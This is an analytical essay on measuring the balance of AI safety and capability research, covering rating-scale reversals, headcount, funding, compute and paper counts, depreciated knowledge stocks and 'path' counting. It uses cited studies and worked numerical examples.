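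Changing the scale can reverse a comparison of expert ratings even more easily, because ratings usually give only an order. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, retells an example by the mathematician Fred Roberts. One group receives ratings of 4, 4 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a second receives 5, 4 and 1. The averages are 4 and 3.33. But if nobody knows how far apart the grades are, 5, 4 and 1 could equally be scored as 200, 100 and 3. The averages are then 100 and 101, which puts the second group ahead. A panel that grades research projects from 1 to 5 for safety and then averages the grades runs the same risk. Comparing medians would avoid it, because any order-preserving change leaves the middle rating in the middle.

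*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) examines how often such reversals are possible in wellbeing research, which relies on people rating their satisfaction with life. It reproduces 73 papers and calculates how unevenly the rating scale would have to be stretched to reverse each result, for example to turn a harmful effect into a helpful one. About 60 percent of the results could change direction under some order-preserving change to the scale. The paper's experiments suggest that people use such scales almost evenly, and the share falls to about 25 percent when only plausible amounts of stretching are allowed.

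Most directions held up, but trade-offs were much less robust. The finding that unemployment lowers wellbeing and income raises it was fairly robust, but the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied a great deal, even with mild bending of the scale. A safety-to-capability exchange rate is the same kind of trade-off, so an assessor who is confident that a project improves safety should be much less confident about how many months of lost time that improvement is worth.

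| Rule | New unit on one side | Moved zero | Bent scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining work | Same verdict | Same verdict | Can reverse |
| World average | Same verdict | Can reverse | Can reverse |
| Fixed threshold, such as 2 to 1 | Can reverse | Same verdict if it compares gains | Can reverse |
| Net effect | Same verdict if the exchange rate changes too | Same verdict | Can reverse, unless the exchange rate varies along the scale |
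| Technology map | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |

### Percentages

Verdicts based on percentages can reverse too, even though percentages have a true zero and no unit. This is because percentages also have a ceiling, so people can measure up from zero or down from the ceiling.

Suppose an AI system's score rises from 90 to 99 percent on a safety test and from 50 to 60 percent on a capability test. The ratio of the safety score to the capability score falls from 1.80 to 1.65, which suggests that safety is falling behind. In terms of odds, the number of safe responses for each unsafe one rises from 9 to 99, while the odds of success on the capability test rise from 1 to 1.5. The ratio of the odds therefore rises from 9 to 66, which suggests that safety is pulling ahead.

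The verdict depends on the unit because cutting unsafe responses from 10 percent to 1 percent makes them ten times rarer but raises the safety score by only a tenth, from 90 percent to 99 percent. The gap is smaller for InstructGPT, which made up information about half as often as GPT-3, while its share of answers without invented facts was only about a third higher.

The same problem arises in official statistics. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, compares breast-cancer screening rates among white and Hispanic women in the United States. The rates were 52.7 and 45.2 percent in 1990, and 68.0 and 60.2 percent in 1998. White women were 1.17 times as likely as Hispanic women to have had a mammogram in 1990 and 1.13 times as likely in 1998, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But Hispanic women were 1.16 times as likely as white women to have missed one in 1990 and 1.24 times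 as likely in 1998, so the gap seems to have widened. Government statisticians noticed the conflict and recommended always measuring the gap by the bad outcome. Scanlan objects that this convention makes reports consistent without showing whether the forces behind the gap have grown or shrunk.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites researchers who think it is meaningful to say that one student's odds of answering correctly are twice another's. It also cites researchers who hold that any order-preserving change to the ability scores behind those odds gives an equally valid model.

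For a safety decision, it makes more sense to start from the harm. If a system receives a million dangerous requests and each unsafe response does about the same damage, raising the share of safe responses from 90 to 99 percent prevents 90,000 of 100,000 harmful responses, so the failure rate is the right measure. But if a single unsafe response would be enough for a catastrophe, and an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts, the attacker will almost certainly succeed at either rate. The improvement then makes the system almost no safer, which isn't reflected in either the scores or the odds.

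### Changing what is counted

Unlike replacing dollars with cents, replacing dollars with papers changes the quantity being measured, not just the unit. Papers don't all cost the same, so no fixed conversion factor can turn dollars into papers.

A hypothetical project publishes 2 of the world's 400 safety papers, or 0.5 percent, and spends $200,000 of the world's $200 million of safety funding, or 0.1 percent. It also adds 0.2 percent to the world's capability research. Under the world-average rule, it passes if safety is measured in papers and fails if safety is measured in money. Both verdicts are meaningful in Suppes and Zinnes's sense, since neither would change if someone counted the money in cents. They differ because this project's papers cost $100,000 each, while the average safety paper costs $500,000. Only reading the papers can show whether they are good value or just minor work.

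It can be hard to tell whether two less familiar measures differ only in their unit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a scale that measures the ability of language models against a reference model, and it describes a way to check. If the scale has a true zero, switching to another reference model should multiply every ability by the same factor, just as kelvin and rankine (which has Fahrenheit-sized degrees but starts at absolute zero) differ only by a factor. A high correlation between the two sets of abilities isn't enough, because Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly but have different zeros.

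### A checklist for published ratios

1. Write down exactly what each number counts, and whether it is a total, a gain or an amount remaining.
2. Check that the project's safety figure has the same unit as the safety figure on the other side of the rule, and do the same for capability.
3. Multiply all the safety figures by ten. If the verdict changes, the rule contains an exchange rate, so find out who chose it and why.
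4. For any score without a true zero, work out how large a shift would reverse the verdict, and whether anyone could reasonably defend a shift that large.
5. Repeat the calculation with a logarithm in place of any quantity that grows by doubling, using gains instead of totals.
6. Turn success rates into failure rates and odds. If they disagree, choose the one that tracks the expected harm.
7. If a score averages several tests relative to a baseline system, change the baseline. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design, compares two computers in this way. With computer A as the baseline, A looks about five times as fast as B, and with B as the baseline, B looks faster.
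8. Try another quantity that fits the decision rule equally well, such as papers in place of money, and publish both results if they disagree.

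## Counting money, people, computing power and papers

The world-average rule approves a project if its ratio of safety to capability research is higher than the world's. To apply it, an assessor needs to know how much of each kind of research is done worldwide. The available estimates come from volunteers' spreadsheets, grant lists, company filings and programs that sort papers by topic. They put the world's ratio, which is the break-even point for a project, anywhere between 0.002 and 0.25.

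### People

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. The 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

To get these numbers, McAleese listed every safety organisation found in a search, looked at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made "an intuitive guess" at the size of its staff. The technical list has 604 people at 67 active organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute has the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40. Google DeepMind has 30 and OpenAI only 15, because McAleese counted only full-time safety teams, not other employees who sometimes contribute.

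Readers found both overcounts and undercounts. One organisation appeared twice. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 people, but someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, apparently because new organisations tended to be missed at first. The reader suggested that the current count could therefore be too low by 50 to 100 percent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

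Part of that revision comes from the assumption in McAleese's newer model that every organisation has always had its present size. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers, for example, appear in the data from 2010 onward. This overstates the field's past size, so the model's estimate of 21 percent growth a year is probably too low.

The number of capability researchers is much harder to estimate. A figure of 300,000 AI workers circulated in 2023, with no explanation of how it was calculated. Dividing 600 by 300,000 gives a break-even ratio of 0.002, or nearly 0.004 if policy staff count as well. But many of those 300,000 presumably work on things like shopping recommendations, which have little to do with the systems that safety researchers worry about. If 10,000 people worked on the most capable general-purpose models (an invented figure), the ratio would be 0.06, or 30 times as high.

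One of McAleese's readers thought that capability staff were growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, and if safety staff are growing by 21 percent, the ratio of safety to capability staff is falling by 7 to 14 percent a year. This is weak evidence, given the problems with the 21 percent figure.

### Which capability researchers matter

Whether one counts 300,000 people or 10,000 also affects how seriously to take side effects. In 2023 an alignment researcher started from a nominal ratio of 1,000 AI workers to every alignment researcher and asked how many of those workers really competed with a safety project on robustness, which means keeping systems reliable when they meet unusual inputs. One leading conference in 2022 had only about 50 papers on robustness, and many of those offered small tricks for protecting existing products. After excluding those, the researcher guessed that about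 ten relevant competitors remained.

If an eleventh person joins a group of ten and is as productive as the others, their line of research speeds up by about 10 percent.

The capability side of the world-average rule need not be ten, because robustness is only one of the problems that somebody building a superintelligence would have to solve. If there were 100 such problems with ten people working on each (these numbers are also invented), the capability side would be 1,000 people. With 300 alignment researchers, the break-even ratio would then be 0.3, compared with 0.001 if all 300,000 people were counted.

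An assessor who excludes irrelevant people from one side of the ratio has to exclude them from the other too. Perhaps only 100 of the 300 alignment researchers worked on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case the ratio is 0.1. Someone who excludes irrelevant people only from the capability side will set the threshold too high and reject projects that would have improved the average.

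The estimate of ten was a guess about one topic, and it depended on most AI researchers not yet taking superintelligence seriously. It reduces the number of competitors so much that the main point would hold even if the estimate were far off, but anyone applying it to a project today would need to recount the competitors.

### Money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists 13 funders of AI safety. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025.

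Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total, which is more than half, but that sum covers all catastrophic risks. Manifund could trace about $530 million in relevant grants. The total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation said it was finalising at least $130 million for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological attacks, but it hadn't published the recipients by November. Using the smaller figure for each funder lowers the total to about $1.26 billion. Some money also appears twice because it passes through two funders.

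The 2025 grants come to about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people McAleese counted, which is plausible for salaries, computing and offices. The 2026 total comes to $1.7 million per person, which suggests either that the field has grown a lot since McAleese's count or that much of the money will pay for other things or for work in later years.

The best figures on the capability side come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. It estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing power to serve customers. These estimates rest on press reports of the company's own projections, but they fit the accounts that Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, computing and infrastructure cost the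 company $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's two computing figures add up to $6.8 billion, which would leave $2.4 billion for the last three months, compared with about $2.0 billion in the previous three, judging by the half-year figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Spending has since grown a lot. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. This includes computing for both research and serving customers. If research took 60 percent of computing costs, as it did in 2025, it cost about $5.9 billion that quarter.

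OpenAI's research spending requires a rougher estimate. The company took in about $10 billion in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so its costs were about $21 billion. At the three companies Epoch AI examined (Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), computing power for research made up between 42 and 59 percent of expenses. Even at 42 percent, OpenAI would have spent $8.8 billion on computing power for research.

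So the two companies together spent roughly $15 billion on computing power for research in three months, not counting researchers' pay. A quarter of the year's expected safety grants is $460 million. The ratio of safety grants to computing spending is about 0.03, or 0.02 with the smaller estimate of grants.

This calculation leaves out capability research at every other company, and including it would lower the ratio. It also leaves out the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, which could matter more than all the grants. If 5 percent of the $15 billion went to safety (an invented share), that would be $750 million, and the ratio would rise from 0.03 to about 0.085. The companies' internal budgets are the hardest part to see, but an assessor who wants a better figure for money should therefore start with them.

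### Computing power

Computers keep records of what they run, so a company should be able to report what share of its computing power goes to safety. But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, and that the best source has been the documents companies file before selling stock. The figure reported from Anthropic's filing combines research with serving customers, so it can't show what share goes to safety.

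Anthropic has begun to publish more useful data. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes measures the company released in September, including how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from July 13 to July 20. Anthropic warned that this division doesn't represent its overall effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. For example, a team working out a mathematical theory of deception might use almost none.

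One week is also a short sample. Suppose a company gives safety research 5 units of computing power every week, and gives capability research 45 units in an ordinary week but 95 while it trains a large model. The safety share is 10 percent in the ordinary week and 5 percent during training, although the safety team has the same resources in both. A company that can choose which week to report can therefore make its safety share look larger. Regular reports with outside auditors, as Lifland proposes, would prevent that.

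Promises are no easier to use. At face value, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent gives a ratio of 0.25 if all the rest went to capability research. But the pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured, and the company's total kept growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units and then used 1,000 over the pledge's four years. The promised 20 units would be 2 percent of the total, for a ratio of 0.02. To check whether the company kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it had secured in 2023 and how much its alignment researchers then received.

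For judging relative progress, the right comparison for a safety team's computing power is the developer's whole research effort, since new methods come from the experiments. People often count only the final training run, which produces the released system, and this can mislead. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final runs. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the company never released. A safety team with $50 million of computing power (an invented sum) would have a tenth as much as the final runs but a hundredth as much as the whole research effort.

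Even a perfect audit of one company wouldn't give a world average, because most AI computing power probably lies outside the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. Some of that power serves customers or runs older kinds of software, so counting the world's chips wouldn't measure how much computing power goes toward advancing capability.

### Papers

Counting papers comes closer to measuring progress than counting money, people or computing power, because papers are something research produces. In 2026 researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model sorted them into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 in the AI safety class.

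| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures give a break-even ratio of 0.091 if all the other papers count as capability research, but some, such as a paper on racial bias in lending software, are not capability research. If the two middle classes made up a fifth of all papers (an invented share), removing them would raise the ratio to about 0.12.

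The line between safety and capability research is also unclear. The largest safety topic is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers over the whole period. Alignment training, which would include a method like InstructGPT's, is second with 457. If an assessor regards alignment training as capability research and moves a fifth of the 2026 safety papers to that category, the ratio falls from 0.091 to 0.071. Splitting each such paper between the two categories would be more accurate, but someone would have to choose the fractions.

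Some kinds of safety research hardly ever appear at these conferences. The model found only 9 papers on control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Much work of this kind comes out as reports, workshop papers and blog posts.

The same project also shows a gap in the headcounts. The researchers searched the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, and in 2026 they found one in only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve. They probably missed some links, but most of the people writing safety papers still seem to work outside the kind of organisation that McAleese listed.

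The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which maps scientific research, uses a much broader definition that includes almost anything people associate with AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a trained program to search a large collection of articles and found about 45,000 on safety from 2018 to 2023. That is about 200 times the conference count, which has only 215 for 2019 to 2023. But safety is about 2 percent of all AI research in ETO's data and just under 1 percent at the conferences over those five years. The shares are close because ETO also counts far more AI research of every kind, with its 2 percent figure implying a total of over two million articles. Dividing the safety papers from one source by the AI papers from the other would therefore give a meaningless share. ETO's 2 percent gives a break-even ratio of 0.020, but its program produces some false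 positives and its data stop before the sharp rise at the conferences.

Neither source covers what companies choose not to publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the companies directly. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each as safety work or not based on its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

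Readers quickly pointed out that the Anthropic result left out a separate website where the company puts many of its safety posts. Google DeepMind's figure has a different bias, because the company publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences that other developers don't do. One reader objected, more basically, that leading developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Finke had expected successful results to appear after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly don't, although companies are often willing to publish safety work.

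This objection seems right, and it affects the conference figures too. If a field produces 100 safety papers and 2,000 capability papers a year, the ratio is 0.05. If companies then start keeping half of the capability papers secret, the published ratio doubles to 0.10 with no change in the research. Secrecy could explain some of the rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent, but it can't explain most of it, because the number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold while the total grew between four and five times.

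### Crowding and quality

Every count so far treats each dollar, person or paper as equal to the next. In a crowded field, extra people tend to repeat one another's work or take on less promising ideas. Suppose that progress in safety grows with its input raised to the power p, and progress in capability with its input raised to the power q. A power of 1 means that doubling the input doubles progress, and a power of 0.5 is the square-root relationship in Gan's example. A small project that adds 1 percent to the safety input then adds about p percent to safety progress. If s, c, S and C now stand for inputs, the project breaks even when

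s/c = (q/p) × (S/C)

If both fields are equally crowded, q/p is 1 and crowding doesn't change the conclusion. If capability is more crowded, with q at 0.25 and p at 0.5, the break-even ratio for money falls from 0.03 to 0.015. The lower ratio is a reason to judge dual-use projects more favorably than the raw figures suggest.

The reason weakens as safety funding grows. Grants are set to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, and if p is 0.5, that would raise the pace of safety progress by about 80 percent. If funding grows faster than the supply of good projects, p could fall, which would push the break-even ratio back up.

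Differences in quality are harder to put into a formula, and a headcount leaves them out. When readers asked how McAleese's total compared with other great efforts, McAleese gave rough figures found with a chatbot's help: about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme, about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, and one person, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravitation.

People often try to deal with this by weighting papers by citations. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article 16. Counting citations therefore raises the safety share from 2 percent to 3.5 percent, and the break-even ratio from 0.020 to 0.036. But researchers also cite a safety paper when its method helps them build better products. The extra citations then partly measure the paper's side effect on capability, which should count against the safety side instead of for it.

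### AI labour

A newer problem with headcounts is that they leave out the research AI systems now do. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February the share was below 1 percent.

"Led" here refers to the level just below complete autonomy on Anthropic's scale of automation, which starts at no AI involvement. At that level, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people supervise. IT之家 explains that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. No task reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator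 on more than 90 percent of the work.

These are a model's judgements of its own role, and they describe how work gets done more than how much. A company can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and still be limited by how fast people do the rest. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

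How much AI assistance distorts the break-even ratio depends on which researchers it helps. Take a company with 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, a ratio of 0.10. If AI makes all of them 1.5 times as productive, the company has the equivalent of 150 safety researchers and 1,500 capability researchers, and the ratio is still 0.10. The ratio falls to about 0.067 if only the capability researchers benefit, and rises to 0.15 if only the safety researchers do.

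Capability research will probably speed up first, because an AI agent can try hundreds of ways to make training cheaper and let a computer check which ones worked. No computer can yet reliably detect whether a model has hidden goals, so people have to spend time judging the results. Some safety work is an exception. For example, a program can often recognise when a prompt has got past a model's safeguards, which makes it easier to automate the search for such prompts. A safety team working on problems like this may gain as much from AI as any capability team.

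Measures of money and computing power include AI labour, because agents run on chips that somebody has to pay for. As agents do more of the research, these two measures should become better guides than headcounts, as long as companies record what the agents worked on. Paper counts also include AI labour, but papers will become easier to write, so a rising count will be weaker evidence of progress than it was in 2019.

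The table collects the figures, each of which applies only to projects measured in the same way.

| Measure | Safety side | Capability side | Safety share | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, widest crowd | 600 technical staff (McAleese) | 300,000 AI workers | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| People, leading models only | 600 technical staff (McAleese) | 10,000 (invented) | 6% | 0.06 |
| Money, grants only | $460 million a quarter (Manifund) | About $15 billion a quarter at OpenAI and Anthropic | 3% | 0.03 |
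| Money, with company safety research | Grants plus 5% of company research (invented) | The other 95% | 8% | 0.085 |
| Computing power, pledge at face value | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by 2023 | The other 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Computing power, after tenfold growth (invented) | The same amount | The rest of the larger total | 2% | 0.02 |
| Papers at three conferences, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% | 0.091 |
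| Articles on a broad definition, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 (ETO) | All other AI articles | 2% | 0.020 |
| The same articles, weighted by citations | 28 citations each on average | 16 for the average AI article | 3.5% | 0.036 |

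## Estimating stocks of knowledge

The world-average rule compares a project with all the safety and capability research in the world, but most available counts cover only one year of the field's spending or publications. This year's research builds on decades of earlier work, some of which is no longer used. Economists comparing clean and dirty car technology have dealt with the same problem by adding up patents and giving old ones less weight each year.

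### Clean and dirty cars

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tests whether expensive fuel pushes the car industry towards cleaner technology. It counts only car inventions from 1978 to 2005 that were patented in all three of the main patent offices, in the United States, Europe and Japan. This removes most of the inventions with little value. It also prevents double counting, since each invention counts once even if it has several patents.

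Patent offices give every patent a code for its technical field. Aghion and colleagues classified the codes for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and the codes for internal combustion engines as dirty. This gave them 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones, or 0.34 clean patents for every dirty one.

Some patents classed as dirty make engines cleaner, such as those for electronic fuel injection, which reduces wasted fuel. Aghion and colleagues call these patents "grey". They count them as dirty in their main results, then repeat the analysis with grey as a third group. Grey patents have an ambiguous effect on emissions because a car that burns less fuel is cheaper to run, so more people want one. Carmakers can also use improvements in engines to increase power instead of saving fuel. Between 1980 and 2004, the horsepower of passenger cars rose by 80 percent and their fuel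 efficiency by only 6.5 percent. Alignment training raises a similar problem when it improves a model's behavior and also increases its sales.

To turn yearly patents into a stock, they use the formula

K_t = (1 − δ) × K_{t−1} + new patents in year t

Here K_t is the stock in year t, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of old knowledge that loses its value each year. Aghion and colleagues set δ at 20 percent, as other studies often do, and checked that their results held at other plausible rates. At 20 percent, a patent counts for about half as much after three years.

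They found that a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Firms with a larger clean stock also went on to produce more clean patents, and the same was true of dirty stocks and dirty patents. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the world's clean stock overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices brought that date forward to 2020.

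How Aghion and colleagues classified grey patents changed the size of the effect more than its direction. When they kept grey as a separate group, a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 8.5 percent more clean patents. When they merged grey with clean to compare their results with an earlier study, the increase was between 4 and 6 percent.

### Two choices that move the ratio

In an invented example, a country starts with 10 clean patents, 20 grey ones and 80 purely dirty ones. Over the next three years it adds 10, 20 and then 30 clean patents, along with 10 grey and 20 purely dirty ones every year. If δ is 20 percent, the clean stock is 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18 after one year, 0.8 × 18 + 20 = 34.4 after two, and 57.5 after three. The grey stock ends at 34.6 and the purely dirty stock at 89.8.

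The table gives the ratio of clean to dirty knowledge at the end of the third year.

| Yearly depreciation | Grey counted as dirty | Grey split equally | Grey counted as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.03 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.87 | 1.27 |

Faster depreciation raises the ratio because most of the clean patents are recent. Reclassifying the grey patents has a larger effect, more than doubling the ratio at 20 percent depreciation. A project that adds one clean patent for every two purely dirty ones has a ratio of 0.5, which exceeds the country's average in only two of the nine cases. The result of the world-average rule therefore depends on the choice of depreciation rate and the classification of grey patents, which have nothing to do with the project.

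The same method works for the conference papers on AI safety. The 2026 papers alone give a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.091. All the papers since 2019 give a ratio of 0.044, or about 0.056 when depreciated at 20 percent a year.

In the car study, clean and dirty cars compete for the same buyers, so it matters when the stock of clean knowledge overtakes the dirty stock. From then on, clean technology should be able to compete without government help. Safety and capability don't compete in this way, because a single AI system needs both. Equal stocks of safety and capability knowledge would therefore have no special meaning, and an assessor would need another way to decide how much safety knowledge is enough.

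### Computing power saved

Aghion and colleagues used patents partly because carmakers rely on them to protect inventions, which isn't true of every industry. An assessor can measure capability knowledge in AI more directly by fixing a level of performance and finding how much computing power developers need to train a system that reaches it. If they needed 100 units last year and need 10 this year, better methods and data have made training ten times as efficient.

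Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at 2 to 6 times, and Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of about 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by weighting several capability levels according to the author's judgement.

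This uncertainty affects how we judge a single project. Suppose a safety project also discovers a way to make training 1.2 times as efficient. Efficiency gains multiply, so we should compare their logarithms. If the field's efficiency grows by a factor of 10 each year, the discovery equals 8 percent of a year's progress. That share is 26 percent if the annual factor is 2, and 5 percent if it is 50.

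The estimates are poor partly because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and because few tests stay difficult long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI adds that the estimates mostly miss improvements in the later stages of training, such as those that teach models to reason. Much of the gain may come from better training data, which people don't usually mean by "better algorithms".

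A deeper problem is that the size of a gain can depend on how much computing power the developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Epoch AI reports the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If the trend continued to runs about three million times larger still, the gain would be more than 20,000-fold, but the experiments stopped far short of that size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm that improves efficiency by a factor of 2 in a small run and 1,000 in a very large one. An assessor who tested that algorithm only on a small model would record a minor side effect. If companies trained larger models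 with it, measured efficiency would rise without any new discovery.

Efficiency also leaves out part of what people mean by capability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much AI research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Similarly, running more copies of a weak model may not make up for what it can't do.

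Tadepalli writes that the overall level of AI technology "has no natural units" and avoids the problem by estimating returns. Returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Returns are the same in any unit, so safety researchers could use them too, but they would first need a measure of safety knowledge that can double.

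### The price of a fixed score

Another approach is to track the price of using AI at a given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent every quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and the price had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

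The detailed data cover about three years, and coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to late 2021. The rate depends on the test, ranging from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. It can also vary widely between mathematics tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one and 3.23-fold on another.

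The price of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year when the score is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than new knowledge.

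Cheaper hardware explains another part of the fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance every year. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 8.7 for everything else. That factor still includes changes in profit margins, and one of Roodman and Bye's readers pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the fall. Another reader expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes failed attempts and the time spent checking the result. The 13-fold figure is a good measure of how fast a fixed level of performance becomes affordable, but it probably overstates how fast knowledge grows.

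Both measures also depend on what counts as performance, so people who disagree about that will get different estimates. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with under a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3 itself. If their preference measures capability, the project cut the computing power needed to write an answer of a given quality by about 99 percent. But the early versions did slightly worse on reading tests, so capability fell slightly if those tests are the measure.

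### Counting paths

Safety knowledge has no agreed equivalent of these units. People might be able to use cost if they could agree on a fixed level of safety to pay for. A proposal from an online forum avoids the need for a unit by counting "paths". A path is a result that is good enough to get a name and that someone has either built on in later research or applied to a real system. A researcher's hunch about something odd inside a model doesn't count until someone uses it.

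Suppose a safety team discovers a new pattern in how language models process text. One safety paper extends the finding, and another uses it to predict what a model will write. Then one capability paper uses it to shorten training, and another finds a more efficient design that does the same thing. The discovery has produced two safety paths and two capability paths, so its ratio of safety to capability is 1 to 1. The proposal guesses that the world's ratio is about 1 to 100 and uses a more optimistic 1 to 10 in its examples. By either standard the discovery was well worth making, and the proposal concludes that alignment research is almost always worth the risk.

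Economists use a similar idea when they value a patent by how many later patents cite it. *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies* (Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen, 2013) found that clean patents receive 43 percent more citations on average than dirty ones. If that average applied to the car patents above, weighting them by citations would raise the clean-to-dirty ratio from 0.34 to 0.49. Unlike a plain citation count, path counting separates a result's use by safety researchers from its use by capability researchers.

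The rule is less clear when a result helps both safety and capability. Suppose a project produces one such result and five that help only capability, and the rest of the world has produced 60 results that help only safety, 960 that help only capability and 40 that help both.

| How to count a dual-use result | Project's ratio | World's ratio | Project passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, as safety | 1/5 = 0.20 | 100/960 = 0.10 | Yes |
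| Twice, once on each side | 1/6 = 0.17 | 100/1,000 = 0.10 | Yes |
| Split, half on each side | 0.5/5.5 = 0.09 | 80/980 = 0.08 | Yes |
| Once, as capability | 0/6 = 0 | 60/1,000 = 0.06 | No |

The project passes by the smallest margin when the assessor splits its result. It would fail if the assessor split the result but took the world's ratio of 0.10 from someone who counted dual-use results twice. Counting them twice seems the most sensible default, since safety researchers can still make full use of an idea that capability researchers also use.

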